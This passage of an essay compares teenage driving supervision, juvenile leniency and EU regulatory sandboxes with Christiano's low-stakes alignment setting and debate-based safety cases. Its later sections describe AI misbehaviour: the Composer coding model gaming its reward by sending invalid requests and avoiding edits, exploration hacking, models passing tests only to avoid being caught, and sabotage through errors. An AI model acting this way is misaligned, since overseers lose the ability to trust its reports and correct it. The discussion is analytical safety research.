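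Ehsani and colleagues also found that learners who made more driving errors under supervision crashed less afterwards. Perhaps their parents gave them harder practice, or let them make a mistake and then talked about it. According to Sparks, parents and instructors often take over before a teenager gets into difficulty. A learner whose parent does this every time will have a clean record but little experience of getting out of trouble. Ehsani's result rests on only 49 crashes, so it needs repeating before anyone encourages learners to make errors.

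More practice seems to help too. The National Academies researchers compared the teenagers who had practised a lot, about 53 hours on average, with those who had practised little, about 17. The group with more practice had fewer crashes and near-crashes once they were driving alone, although the benefit appeared mainly among girls. But they exceeded the speed limit for 31% of their driving time, compared with 28% in the group with little practice. The extra hours may have improved their skill without making them more willing to obey the limit when no adult was there.

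The teenagers did keep wearing their seat belts. Between 95 and 99% wore them at every stage, with or without an adult. Wearing a belt takes almost no effort, whereas keeping to the speed limit means arriving later, so they may simply not have been tempted to stop.

### Fatal crashes at 16 and 18

If a supervised learner misses some lessons, protection might only postpone the mistakes. The best-known evidence for this comes from Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011), in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*. They examined fatal crashes in every US state from 1986 to 2007, a period in which 43 states introduced graduated licensing. For each quarter, they compared states with and without a programme, adjusting for factors such as unemployment, fuel use, drink-driving laws and the crash rates of older drivers.

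The table gives their results for strong programmes, which restrict both night driving and passengers. A ratio of 1 would mean the programme made no difference, and 0.74 means 26% fewer drivers in fatal crashes.

| Driver's age | Ratio compared with no programme | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| 17 | 0.91 | 0.83 to 1.01 |
| 18 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.23 |
| 19 | 1.05 | 0.98 to 1.13 |
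| 16 to 19 together | 0.97 | 0.92 to 1.03 |

Fatal crashes are more common at 18 than at 16, so a 12% rise at 18 can cancel most of a 26% fall at 16. According to the journal's press release, *Stronger teen graduated driver licensing program show mixed results* (2011), there had been 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers since 1996, and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds, under strong and weak programmes combined. An early draft of the paper, included in the lead author's dissertation, *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems and Graduated Driver Licensing Program* (Masten, 2011), also counted drivers aged 17 and 19. It described 75% of the reduction among younger teenagers as "merely delayed rather than prevented".

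Masten and his co-authors did not know why the figure rose at 18, but one possible reason they suggested is that graduated licensing delays driving alone by at least six months. Supervised driving "is co-driving", they write, and teenagers have to drive alone to learn self-regulation and what it means to be fully responsible for a car. Teenagers may also drive less at 16 and 17 under the new rules, and so reach 18 with less practice.

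Another possibility is that more teenagers are waiting until 18, when most programmes end, and starting to drive with no supervised stage. Masten told the Associated Press that there was "an incentive right now to skip out", as CBS News' *Fatal Crashes On The Rise For 18-Year-Old Drivers* reports. The study can't distinguish this from the other explanations because it counts crashes per person of each age, without recording which drivers had gone through a programme or how many 18-year-olds were driving.

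Later research gives reasons to doubt the rise in crashes at 18. *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure* (Foss, Masten and Martell, 2014) reports that newer studies have generally found neither more crashes at 18 nor a notable increase in people getting licences at that age. Foss and Masten had also worked on the 2011 paper. Surveys differ on why teenagers wait to get a licence. In one mentioned by CBS News, a quarter of the 18-year-olds without a licence blamed the hassle of the requirements. In another, cited in the 2014 report, teenagers rarely gave graduated licensing as a reason for waiting.

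Foss and colleagues also followed individual drivers, over 500,000 in California and over a million in North Carolina, for up to three years after they started driving alone. Teenagers who got their licence at 16 under graduated licensing were less likely to crash than 16-year-olds licensed under the old system. This suggests that graduated licensing does more than postpone teenagers' crashes, although some of the gain must come from the restrictions still in force during their first months alone. People who waited until 18 had about as many crashes in their first year as those who started at 16 or 17, but the most crashes with injuries of any age group.

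Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, found a similar weakness in Ohio, where new drivers aged 18 and over are exempt from graduated licensing and compulsory training. Among 136,643 people under 25, those who got their licence at 18 had the highest crash rates. Skipping the programme isn't necessarily the cause, because people who start late may differ from early starters in, for example, money or access to a car.

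New Jersey is a useful exception because its rules cover all new drivers under 21, so nobody can avoid them by waiting until 18. An editorial published alongside the 2011 paper noted that crash rates had fallen there among both 17- and 18-year-olds. If supervision left people unprepared, New Jersey's 18-year-olds should have been affected too. 4ni's *Kimmins Meets St Colman’s Students Ahead Of Graduated Driver Licensing Launch* (2026) reports that Northern Ireland's scheme applies to new learners of any age. That scheme will provide another test, but it is too new to have results.

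Therefore, the extra deaths at 18, if they are real, probably came more from people who skipped the protection than from people it left naive. The Virginia recordings are better evidence that supervision postpones some mistakes, because the same teenagers had far more crashes as soon as the adults were gone. Those mistakes were postponed by months rather than two years.

### What a supervisor needs

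A supervised sixteen-year-old drives a car as deadly as an adult's, but crashes about as rarely as an adult. So supervision can keep a powerful learner's mistakes from doing much harm, at least where the supervisor is able to prevent that harm. A parent in the passenger seat usually is, but without a driving instructor's second brake pedal, the parent often has to rely on the learner to act.

At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 13 metres a second. If the parent needs one second to notice a danger and shout, and the teenager needs another to react, the car travels about 27 metres before it begins to slow down. A good supervisor therefore has to speak before the danger is obvious. *HazAPP*, a driving-simulator trial, is testing whether parents can learn to point out hazards early enough for a teenager to slow down or change position without braking hard. AI agents often leave no time for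 a warning, because they can take many actions while the person watching is still reading about the first.

The supervisor also has to be better than the learner at seeing what is about to go wrong, as parents generally are. In the Virginia videos, distracted adults returned their attention to the road more quickly than teenagers did and responded faster to problems ahead. A second novice in the passenger seat might notice a red light but miss the parked van that hides a child. Supervision becomes much harder if the learner is more skilled than the supervisor, who then can't easily tell a clever move from a dangerous one.

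Supervision also takes a lot of adult time, because a parent supervises one learner at a time and can do little else meanwhile. Virginia requires 45 hours of supervised practice, and an adult has to be in the car for all of them. Families don't always complete the hours. The recordings of the less practised group show an average of 17, though some of these learners may have practised in other cars. This may be why Masten's dissertation found that no required number of supervised hours was associated with a net fall in fatal crashes, whereas a learner stage of nine to twelve months was. A state can check how long a learner has held a permit much more easily than whether an adult was in the car.

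Simons-Morton suggests that adults should withdraw supervision more gradually during teenagers' first months of driving alone. Most of the Virginia parents did not do this. Adults made up nearly 90% of passengers in the learner stage and less than 8% afterwards, and they rode least often with the teenagers who had practised least.

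## Forgiveness in juvenile law and in rules for AI developers

Weakness and supervision prevent a lot of harm, but never all of it. People use the word "forgiveness" for two different responses to the harm that still happens. One is to compensate the victim. The other is to spare the learner lasting punishment, so that a boy who broke a window at 12 can still get a job at 20.

As with the neighbour's broken window, only repair reduces the victim's loss. A victim may even end up worse off if the thief is 14 than if he is 40, because a 14-year-old has no wages to repay her with.

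### How the law spares children

Most countries set an age below which no court can convict a child of a crime. It is 10 in England and Wales, 12 in Scotland and 14 in Germany. The two boys who killed a toddler in Liverpool in 1993 were 10, so an English jury could convict them of murder. A German court could not have tried them, even though the harm to the toddler and his parents would have been the same.

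Children above the minimum age usually go to a juvenile court, which can order supervision, treatment or time in custody. Many US states then let a judge seal the record. Police and prosecutors can often still open it, but most employers and landlords can't.

The best-known American argument for leniency toward the young is in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005). Christopher Simmons was 17 when he and a younger friend broke into Shirley Crook's house in Missouri, tied her up and threw her off a railway bridge into a river, where she drowned. A jury recommended the death penalty and the judge imposed it. The Court ruled, five to four, that the Constitution forbids executing anyone for a crime committed before 18.

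Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that minors are less mature and more reckless than adults, and give in more easily to pressure. Since they can't simply leave a bad home or neighbourhood, they have a "greater claim than adults to be forgiven" for failing to escape its influence. Their characters are still forming, so even a terrible crime is weak evidence that a minor is beyond reform.

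The point about character is partly a prediction about whether an offender will change, and Kennedy admitted that this is hard to predict in any one case, since even expert psychologists struggle to tell a young offender who is going through a phase from the rare one who will never change. Missouri wanted juries to decide case by case, but Kennedy preferred a fixed age because he thought a brutal crime would make jurors forget the offender's youth. At Simmons's trial, the prosecutor had told the jury that being 17 made him scarier.

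The ruling spared Simmons very little, since his new sentence was life in prison with no release unless the governor intervened. It also did nothing for Crook's husband, daughter and two sisters, who had told the jury how her death had affected them.

Leniency might even increase the number of mistakes. Simmons had assured his friends that they could "get away with it" because they were minors. Kennedy thought it very unlikely that teenagers weigh the risk of execution before they kill, but Simmons evidently gave the risk of punishment some thought, though he badly misjudged it. One boy's boast doesn't show how most teenagers think, but it fits poorly with the argument that they plan little.

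### Who pays instead

In England and the United States, a victim can usually sue the child, but a child rarely has anything to pay with. Parents there are not automatically liable, but a court may make them pay if they were careless, for instance by leaving a gun within a child's reach. Most US states also have statutes that make parents pay for damage their children do on purpose, usually up to a limit. Virginia's statute covers property damage and has long had a limit of $2,500 per incident, far below the $10 million Richneck verdict. In France, parents must generally pay for the damage their children do even if the parents did nothing wrong.

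Household insurance may pay when a child breaks something by accident, but policies commonly exclude deliberate damage. Parents or victims therefore tend to pay for children's moral mistakes.

When parents do pay for the damage, the loss moves from the victim to them. They can usually afford it because children are weak, so the parents typically have to replace only something like a window or a bicycle, whereas no payment could make up for a murder in this way.

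### Whether leniency is a good bet

Sparing young offenders makes sense if most of them will stop offending. Psychologist Terrie Moffitt argued in *Adolescence-Limited and Life-Course-Persistent Antisocial Behavior* (1993) that most do. Arrest rates peak at about 17. The number of active offenders falls by more than half by the early twenties, and almost 85% of former delinquents have stopped by 28.

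Moffitt argues that juvenile delinquents fall into two groups. A small group behaves badly at every age. A much larger group does so only in adolescence, when teenagers have adult bodies but few adult privileges, and copy delinquents who seem to have more. Most of this larger group stop when adult life gives them better options.

Her evidence came mostly from 1,037 New Zealand children born in 1972 and 1973. About 5% of the boys scored above average for antisocial behaviour at all seven assessments from age 3 to 15, and they, their parents and their teachers all described it as severe. Between 11 and 15, about a third of the boys began behaving antisocially too. Tremblay had found no group of Montreal boys who became violent after age 6 and stayed violent, but he counted only physical force. Moffitt counted all kinds of lawbreaking, which many boys began much later.

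By age 15, the newcomers matched the persistent boys in how many kinds of law they had broken, how often they had broken them, and how many times they had appeared in juvenile court. Going by those proportions, about seven in every eight delinquent boys of that age were newcomers, so a judge who guessed that a boy in court would grow out of it would usually have been right.

But the judge could not have done much better than guess. Moffitt cites an American study by Delbert Elliott and David Huizinga, who tried to predict at the time of first arrest which teenagers would become career offenders. Using what officials typically know, such as the offence, the teenager's age and whether his friends were delinquent, they did no better than chance. Adding how much crime the teenagers admitted to and how many emotional problems they had improved the predictions by only 7%. According to Moffitt,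 telling the two groups apart requires knowing how a teenager behaved before adolescence.

Sealing a juvenile record keeps useful information from employers, because an arrest before the teenage years is the best single predictor of a long criminal career.

Moffitt reports that the most persistent 5 or 6% of offenders commit about half of all known crimes. If courts treated everyone leniently, most of the people they spared would stop offending, but the few who continued would hurt many others.

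Later research supports the broad pattern but finds exceptions. *Male Antisocial Behaviour in Adolescence and Beyond*, Moffitt's own review 25 years on, concludes that the theory has held up well. *Do Conduct Problem Pathways Differ for Black and Minority Ethnic Children* objects to the label "adolescent-limited", because bad behaviour that starts in adolescence doesn't always end there. *Mid-life outcomes of young people’s antisocial behavior* finds that people in the 1970 British Cohort Study whose bad behaviour started in adolescence still had a higher risk of arrest and many other problems at 46.

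The British study also had a third group, who behaved badly as children, stopped before adolescence, and turned out much better. *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour* notes that in New Zealand this group was as large as the persistent one. These children had learned restraint while they were still too weak to do much damage. Perhaps they were also easier cases to begin with.

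### Juvenile court against adult court

Young people might stop offending whether or not anyone is lenient with them. A better test of leniency's effect is to compare those who went to juvenile court with those who went to adult court, although juvenile courts punish too.

In *The Transfer of Juveniles to Criminal Court* (1996), Donna Bishop, Charles Frazier and colleagues matched each of 2,738 young people in Florida whose cases had gone to adult court with one who had stayed in the juvenile system. They matched them by factors such as age, sex, race, current charge and past record. In less than two years, police rearrested 30% of those who had gone to adult court and 19% of the others.

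Matching can't capture everything a prosecutor knows. For example, a prosecutor may have sent a boy to adult court because he threatened a witness, and such a boy might have been more likely to reoffend whichever court heard his case. Jeffrey Fagan's *The Comparative Advantage of Juvenile versus Criminal Court Sanctions on Recidivism* (1996) avoids this problem by comparing 15- and 16-year-olds charged with robbery or burglary in New York, where the law sent them to adult court, with similar teenagers in New Jersey, where they went to juvenile court. Police rearrested 76% of the New York robbers and 67% of the New Jersey robbers. Rearrest rates for burglars did not clearly differ between the states.

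The states may have differed in other ways, such as how often their police made arrests. Steven Zane, Brandon Welsh and Daniel Mears pooled studies of this kind in *Juvenile Transfer and the Specific Deterrence Hypothesis* (2016), but the results varied too much to establish an average effect in either direction. The safest reading is that harsher courts don't reliably make young people behave better, so sparing young people from those courts probably does little harm to future victims on average.

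A past victim can agree that the boy who robbed her is unlikely to rob anyone else and still think that he owes her something. Kennedy decided that the case for punishment as a way "to right the balance for the wrong to the victim" is weaker when the offender is a minor, but for the victim the wrong is no smaller. Victims' families don't all want the same thing, though. In Simmons's case, the Court received briefs from Justice for All, a victims' group that supports the death penalty, and from Murder Victims' Families for Reconciliation, which opposes it.

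### Regulatory sandboxes in the EU

The nearest thing to a juvenile court in AI law is the regulatory sandbox, which lets a company try out a new product for a limited time under official supervision. Trials may take place in real-world conditions, since this kind of sandbox isn't a closed computing environment. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016. Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, requires every member state to set up or join a sandbox.

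Any person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or plans to, may apply to join a regulatory sandbox, but none has to. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58* requires that the selection criteria be fair and transparent, that applicants get an answer within three months, and that small firms pay nothing except in unusual cases. The European Commission's draft of the detailed rules would admit only systems not yet on the market or undergoing changes, according to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*.

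The developer and the national authority first agree on a plan for the trial. If a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights turns up, someone has to reduce it, and the authority can stop the trial if nothing works. The amended text, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, then treats the two kinds of forgiveness separately:

| | What happens in the sandbox |
|---|---|
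| Fines for breaking the AI Act | Authorities impose none if the developer keeps to the plan and terms and follows official guidance in good faith |
| Fines under other laws | The same, if the authorities responsible for those laws helped to supervise the trial and gave guidance |
| Damage to third parties | The developer remains liable under ordinary EU and national law |

The difference makes sense, because a fine goes to the state, so waiving it takes nothing from an injured person. Waiving liability would leave her to bear the loss from a mistake that the developer learns from. Suppose a company tests an AI system that screens job applicants, and it wrongly rejects a qualified nurse. The company chose to join the trial and benefits from it, while she may not have known about it. A company that has to compensate people like her also has a reason to start with ten applicants instead of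 ten thousand.

Even if the nurse is entitled to compensation, she may not get it. She has to find out that the system caused her rejection and prove it, and the company must have the money to pay. EU lawmakers particularly want start-ups in these schemes, and a start-up that fails may be no better able to pay than a 14-year-old. Article 57 does not require participants to carry insurance.

Juvenile courts and regulatory sandboxes also treat records in opposite ways. A judge seals a young offender's file to give him a fresh start. The authority running a sandbox writes an exit report on what the developer did and learned, and on how the system performed under supervision. Other regulators must count the report in the developer's favour when they check the product. The report becomes public only if both the developer and the authority agree.

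Few of these sandboxes exist yet. Marcelin, writing in April 2026, cites an August 2025 count in which Spain was the only one of the 27 member states with a sandbox in operation, and 16 had not announced any plans. Spain's opened with 12 systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open a sandbox, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that deadline, amended the Act to give them until 2 August 2027. The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office run a sandbox for, among other things, systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which could include chatbots from the largest AI companies.

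The EU has also postponed most rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service. Until then, the developer of a high-risk system can't break those rules, so the promise not to fine it for breaking them gives it little protection.

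Marcelin reports that studies of financial sandboxes found less legal uncertainty and more investment. Both benefit companies and investors, but they don't show whether the trials harmed fewer customers. He also warns that AI developers might choose the least strict country. On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes of all kinds, including procedures to stop trials that could cause harm, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles are a recommendation, so they may not do much to keep developers from seeking out the least strict country.

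### Forgiving a model

Article 57 spares the company, but it is less clear what sparing the model would mean. A model has no money or liberty to lose, so it can't be punished with a fine or prison. If it deceives a customer, its developer can retrain it, take away some of its permissions or withdraw it. Retraining replaces punishment, and its only purpose is to change what the model does next, so a merciful developer has no extra suffering to waive. Letting the model carry on working as before is the choice that resembles forgiveness.

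The case for letting children carry on is that they will probably outgrow the fault. Augustine said this of babies, and Moffitt's figures show much the same for teenagers. A model doesn't outgrow its faults in this way. Developers usually stop adjusting its parameters before release, and an unchanged model that lies to one customer in a thousand this year will lie at the same rate next year in the same circumstances.

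If a teenager commits 20 offences in one year and the number halves every year after that, his total never reaches 40. A model that doesn't change and commits 20 every year reaches 40 after two years and 200 after ten. Waiting for the teenager to grow up gives him time to improve, but waiting wouldn't reduce the model's yearly offences.

Some AI systems do change in use. An agent may keep notes on earlier tasks and consult them later, and the AI Act's definition allows for systems that adapt after release. But an agent could just as easily learn from its notes that a forbidden shortcut works. Jobs and families tend to push teenagers towards better behaviour as they grow up, and nobody has found a comparable tendency in software that people leave alone.

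Kennedy's point about bad surroundings seems to fit a model, which didn't choose its training data or the company that made it any more than a child chooses a violent home. That is a reason to hold the company responsible, but it doesn't give customers a reason to put up with a model that still deceives them.

One advantage of retraining over growing up is that the developer can check the result. It can give the model the same temptation a thousand times before retraining and a thousand times afterwards, whereas Elliott and Huizinga had to make their predictions from a single arrest. But a model that passes may, like some punished children, have learned only to avoid getting caught. Moffitt could tell the persistent boys from the others because researchers had followed them since they were three. A newly retrained model has no such history, and because retraining has changed its weights,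 the earlier version's years of good conduct are only partial evidence of how it will behave.

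## Christiano's low-stakes setting: when an AI can learn from its mistakes

A released model that nobody retrains will repeat its faults, but a developer can keep retraining a model while it is in use. The model's mistakes then become training data, and later versions should make fewer of them. In a 2021 post, Paul Christiano, who had led the team aligning language models at OpenAI, described the conditions under which this retraining would be enough.

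Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions. We care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain it. Sorting a company's incoming mail is usually low-stakes, because ten misfiled letters won't ruin the company, but controlling a dam's floodgates is not, because a single wrong decision could cause a disaster.

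The definition rules out any AI that could quickly seize resources from people or corrupt its own training, because a few bad decisions would then leave developers unable to correct it. If the AI can do neither, developers who see it trying can keep retraining it until it stops.

The low-stakes condition concerns the AI's surroundings rather than the AI. Christiano explained the advantage of this on Daniel Filan's podcast, AXRP. He said that researchers who simply assume part of their algorithm will work well are relying on a "magical ingredient", whereas he assumes only that "it's impossible to mess things up super fast". The everyday explanation of why children's mistakes do little harm likewise assumes nothing about the child's character.

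### The formula

The exact version uses three quantities:

- **ρ** (the Greek letter rho) is the greatest loss that any one decision can cause.
- **k** is the number of decisions the AI takes before retraining catches up with a given decision.
- **T** is the total number of decisions.

The comparison is with an aligned system, one that does what people want at every step. Christiano's target is to lose no more, relative to that system, than about

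**ρ × k × √T**

"About" means that the true limit may be some fixed multiple of this. Ignoring that multiple, suppose that one decision can lose at most $10 and that the AI takes 1,000 decisions before retraining catches up:

| Decisions taken (T) | Limit on total loss | Average per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10 million | $10 |
| 100 million | $100 million | $1 |
| 10 billion | $1 billion | 10 cents |

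The total keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average falls. The first row guarantees nothing, because even an AI that never learned could lose at most $10 per decision. The formula is informative only once T is larger than k squared, which is a million decisions if retraining takes 1,000 decisions to catch up, or 10,000 if it takes 100.

Christiano measures the loss from a decision by supposing that the AI behaves perfectly from then on. If an agent e-mails a customer's password to a stranger on Monday and the stranger empties the account on Friday, the whole loss counts as loss from Monday's decision. Likewise, an agent that takes control of the company's backups has already made a decision with a large loss, even if nothing has broken yet.

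Counting this way lets Christiano add up the losses. If a perfect run would be worth $100, a bad decision that costs $4 leaves $96, and a later one that costs $1 leaves $95, for a total loss of $5. An AI that decides nearly as well as the aligned system at each step will therefore do nearly as well overall.

The formula comes from online learning, the mathematics of learners that have to act while they learn. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, defines a learner's "regret" as its total loss minus the total loss it would have had by always making the same decision, the best one in hindsight. Christiano replaces that fixed decision with the aligned system.

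His target is looser than it needs to be, at least where the theory applies. When feedback arrives after a constant delay, the best achievable regret grows with √(k × T) rather than k × √T, according to the textbook *Online Learning* (2019). In the example, this would cut the average loss after a million decisions from $10 to about 32 cents. Real delays vary. A program may crash within seconds, while bad hiring advice may take a year to show. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives limits on regret that depend on the sum of all the delays, so a few long delays needn't raise the limit much.

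### When one decision can cost a billion dollars

Now suppose that one decision can lose $1 billion, with k still at 1,000. After ten billion decisions, the formula allows an average loss of $10 million per decision, or $100 quadrillion in total, which is hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. Getting the average down to 10 cents would take 10²⁶ decisions, or about three trillion years at a million decisions a second. Even the textbook's tighter limit allows an average loss of over $300,000 per decision after ten billion decisions.

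The mathematics is still correct, but no company could survive long enough to benefit from it. Christiano therefore adds that the target is meaningful only if ρ × k, the damage the AI can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. That product is $10,000 in the first example and $1 trillion in the second.

A system can also perform well on average and still cause a disaster. Christiano asked Filan to imagine a system that works well except that, once in a quadrillion decisions, "it just decides now it's time to start killing all the humans". Testing a sample of its decisions wouldn't reveal this, and retraining it afterwards wouldn't help.

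### New situations

Developers normally worry that a model's good behaviour may not carry over to situations that weren't in its training. Researchers call the change from old situations to new ones distributional shift. It poses no special danger in the low-stakes setting, because the model keeps training on the situations it actually encounters, so developers don't have to anticipate every difficult case.

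Suppose the tax rules change on 1 January and an AI bookkeeper starts getting every invoice wrong. With the original figures, it can lose at most $10,000 before it is retrained on the first new invoice. The next version may still make mistakes, but it will have been trained on some of the new invoices, and the version after that on more.

The argument also covers a model that behaves well in the laboratory just to pass its tests. Once its daily work is also its training, developers can train against its misbehaviour there. The argument doesn't cover a sudden rise in the stakes, when the model might do irreparable damage before the next retraining. Frequent changes are also a problem, because the model has to learn again after each one. For example, a bookkeeper whose rules changed every thousand invoices might keep making enough mistakes to remain expensive to employ.

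### Weakness and supervision in the formula

A child's weakness lowers ρ, and supervision and repair can lower it too. Close supervision also lowers k. If a parent objects to each blow, the child strikes once between lessons rather than fifty times. Forgiveness lets T grow large enough for the average to fall.

The simpler cost formula took the number of mistakes as given. Christiano's adds learning, and so describes how mistakes can become rarer with practice.

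Low k can't make up for very high ρ, because k can't fall below one. Even an immediate correction of the boy at Richneck Elementary School would have come after the shot. Similarly, a parent sitting beside a learner driver protects people mainly by preventing crashes, rather than by discussing them promptly afterwards.

For an AI, k is measured in decisions rather than hours. If retraining takes five hours, an agent that makes 200 decisions an hour will make 1,000 in the meantime, and a thousand copies of it will make a million. A popular product therefore has a higher k than an unpopular one, unless its developer retrains it more often.

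### An accurate objective

Christiano first assumes that the developer can calculate exactly how good each decision was. He admits nobody can, partly because the best choice may depend on facts that come out only years later. He settles for an AI that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people can know at the time.

Errors in judging decisions don't fade with practice. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adds a second term to the formula for them, ρ × ε′ × T, where ε′ (epsilon prime) is the share of decisions that the AI still gets wrong after training. If ε′ is 1% and ρ is $10, this adds 10 cents per decision. After ten billion decisions, these errors may cost as much as learning does. After a trillion, the cost of learning has fallen to 1 cent per decision, but these errors still cost 10 cents.

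Cursor, a programming software company, provides an example of fast retraining with a flawed objective. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on real users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison run on users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

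Composer has to send a correctly written request to read a file or run a command. The training system originally threw away any example with an invalid request, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by sending invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

Composer also learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky changes, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, so the habit was harder to spot in any one conversation. The staff noticed that Composer was editing less and less code, and changed the scoring.

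Composer learned these tricks from fast retraining as efficiently as it learned anything useful. But the harm was small, mostly wasted time for programmers, and Cursor could correct both the objective and the model. This is good evidence that an AI can learn from low-stakes mistakes when users can tell that something has gone wrong. It is weaker evidence for longer tasks, where users might reply only every few hours and the model could do much more before anyone objected.

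### Training that finds good solutions

The mathematical guarantee holds for convex losses, which are shaped roughly like a bowl, so walking downhill from any point takes you to the bottom. The losses of neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI models, are more like a mountain range, where walking downhill can leave you stuck in a high valley.

Keeping regret low is computationally hard for non-convex losses in general, and no deterministic method can always bring the average regret down to zero. But Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, proved that a randomised method achieves the same √T rate if it has a procedure that finds nearly the best solution to each training problem. They think this assumption is reasonable because ordinary training seems to find such solutions for neural networks in practice. Their proof shows that good training would be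 enough to keep regret low, though it doesn't remove the computational difficulty.

Christiano makes a similar assumption. He argues that if training misses the best solution, it handicaps aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. This argument holds only if an aligned model is about as easy to find as an unaligned one. He replies that we would have to show this for any satisfactory alignment method anyway, and says he would change his mind if experiments contradicted him.

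A model might also interfere with the search. Buhl and colleagues worry about "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids certain well-rewarded strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Similarly, a child who hates the piano might play badly on purpose so that nobody signs him up for more lessons, and even a teacher with a perfect ear might not find out how well he can play.

### Mistakes nobody can recover from

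Hazan points out that online learning theory needs a limit on losses because a learner might otherwise never recover from its first step. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) write in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. They drop that assumption and study a learner that can make irreparable mistakes but can ask a mentor what to do.

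Good average performance is no longer enough, because the learner has to avoid catastrophe on every decision. If it has a 99.9% chance of doing so each time, its chance of getting through 1,000 decisions is about 37%, and its chance of getting through 10,000 is below 0.01%. In Christiano's low-stakes setting, a learner that made one mistake in a thousand decisions might be doing very well.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner must either ask the mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn, and the right action in one situation is usually safe in similar ones, the learner can ask less and less often while its total extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks towards zero. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), shows how to turn any algorithm that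 does well in ordinary online learning into one that avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor.

Parents already use both methods. They let a toddler learn by trial and error that other children dislike being pushed, but for years they hold the child's hand at the road and say when to cross. The second method requires a mentor who knows what is safe, and an AI doing work that no person fully understands may not have one.

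### Making real work low-stakes

Buhl and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe how a company might keep the stakes low for a fairly powerful AI. The AI does research inside a data centre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps twelve hours and sends out something like a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre.

The agent trains by debate throughout. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer or action is right, a model of a human judge picks the winner, and the agent learns from the verdict. The paper has to pass further rounds of debate before anyone uses it.

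The remaining danger is that the agent's errors add up to sabotage, such as a false paper that passes every check. To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues treat each error as if a skilled enemy had chosen it, and ask how many errors sabotage would need. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and one in a thousand is bad, there will be about ten bad actions. Sabotage that needed a hundred would then be unlikely to succeed.

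The reset matters because an agent that could carry plans from one run to the next might spread its hundred bad actions over ten runs. Even with resets, it might make misleading but technically true statements, and the judge might miss them every time. Buhl and colleagues also note that the argument fails in high-stakes work, where a few bad actions are enough to cause serious harm.

### Harm in small steps

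Christiano himself warns that low stakes don't make an AI safe if people can't tell what it is doing. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Things could still go badly wrong there if people understood none of the pieces.

He told Filan that he expects something like this if alignment fails, with the world starting to "gradually drift off the rails". He compares people in that world to a very rich person whose instructions somehow never lead to anything and who can't find out who is responsible.

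The formula doesn't rule out such a drift, because it applies only if somebody can judge each decision accurately. Suppose a ministry's AI adviser makes 10,000 small recommendations, each moving a little authority from officials to software and saving some money. If the officials approve every one, retraining will produce an adviser that makes more recommendations like these.

### Whether this version is solved

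A later commenter on Christiano's post thinks existing techniques are now good enough to "declare victory" on the low-stakes problem, though without anything close to a formal proof. Some evidence supports this view. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for staff at the AI company Anthropic, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". Developers have also found and fixed many faults in the way the theory suggests, as Cursor did with Composer.

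But the same essay argues that developers have so far faced only the easy version of the problem, in which a person can read what the model did and see whether it was wrong. The hard version begins when the model's work is too complex for people to judge. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes a similar view, that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman. The essay dates from 2025, and models have become far more capable since, so people may no longer be able to check everything a model does.

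The commenter is probably right about work that people can check, such as most short programming tasks. Christiano's problem is wider, because his setting excludes only sudden disasters and still includes decisions that nobody understands. Buhl and colleagues tried to solve this wider problem for a single agent in a sealed data centre, and concluded that the argument for the agent's safety was not yet strong. They had no reliable way to rule out exploration hacking, and they expected good human judgement to be one of the hardest things to secure.

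## AI systems running small shops

A small shop comes close to Christiano's low-stakes setting, because an agent that charges too little for a can of cola loses very little money. It can also serve as an apprenticeship, in which a learner does real work but has little power to do harm. In the best-documented attempt, Project Vend, Anthropic let its model Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, which tests the safety of AI agents by giving them businesses to run.

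### The office refrigerator

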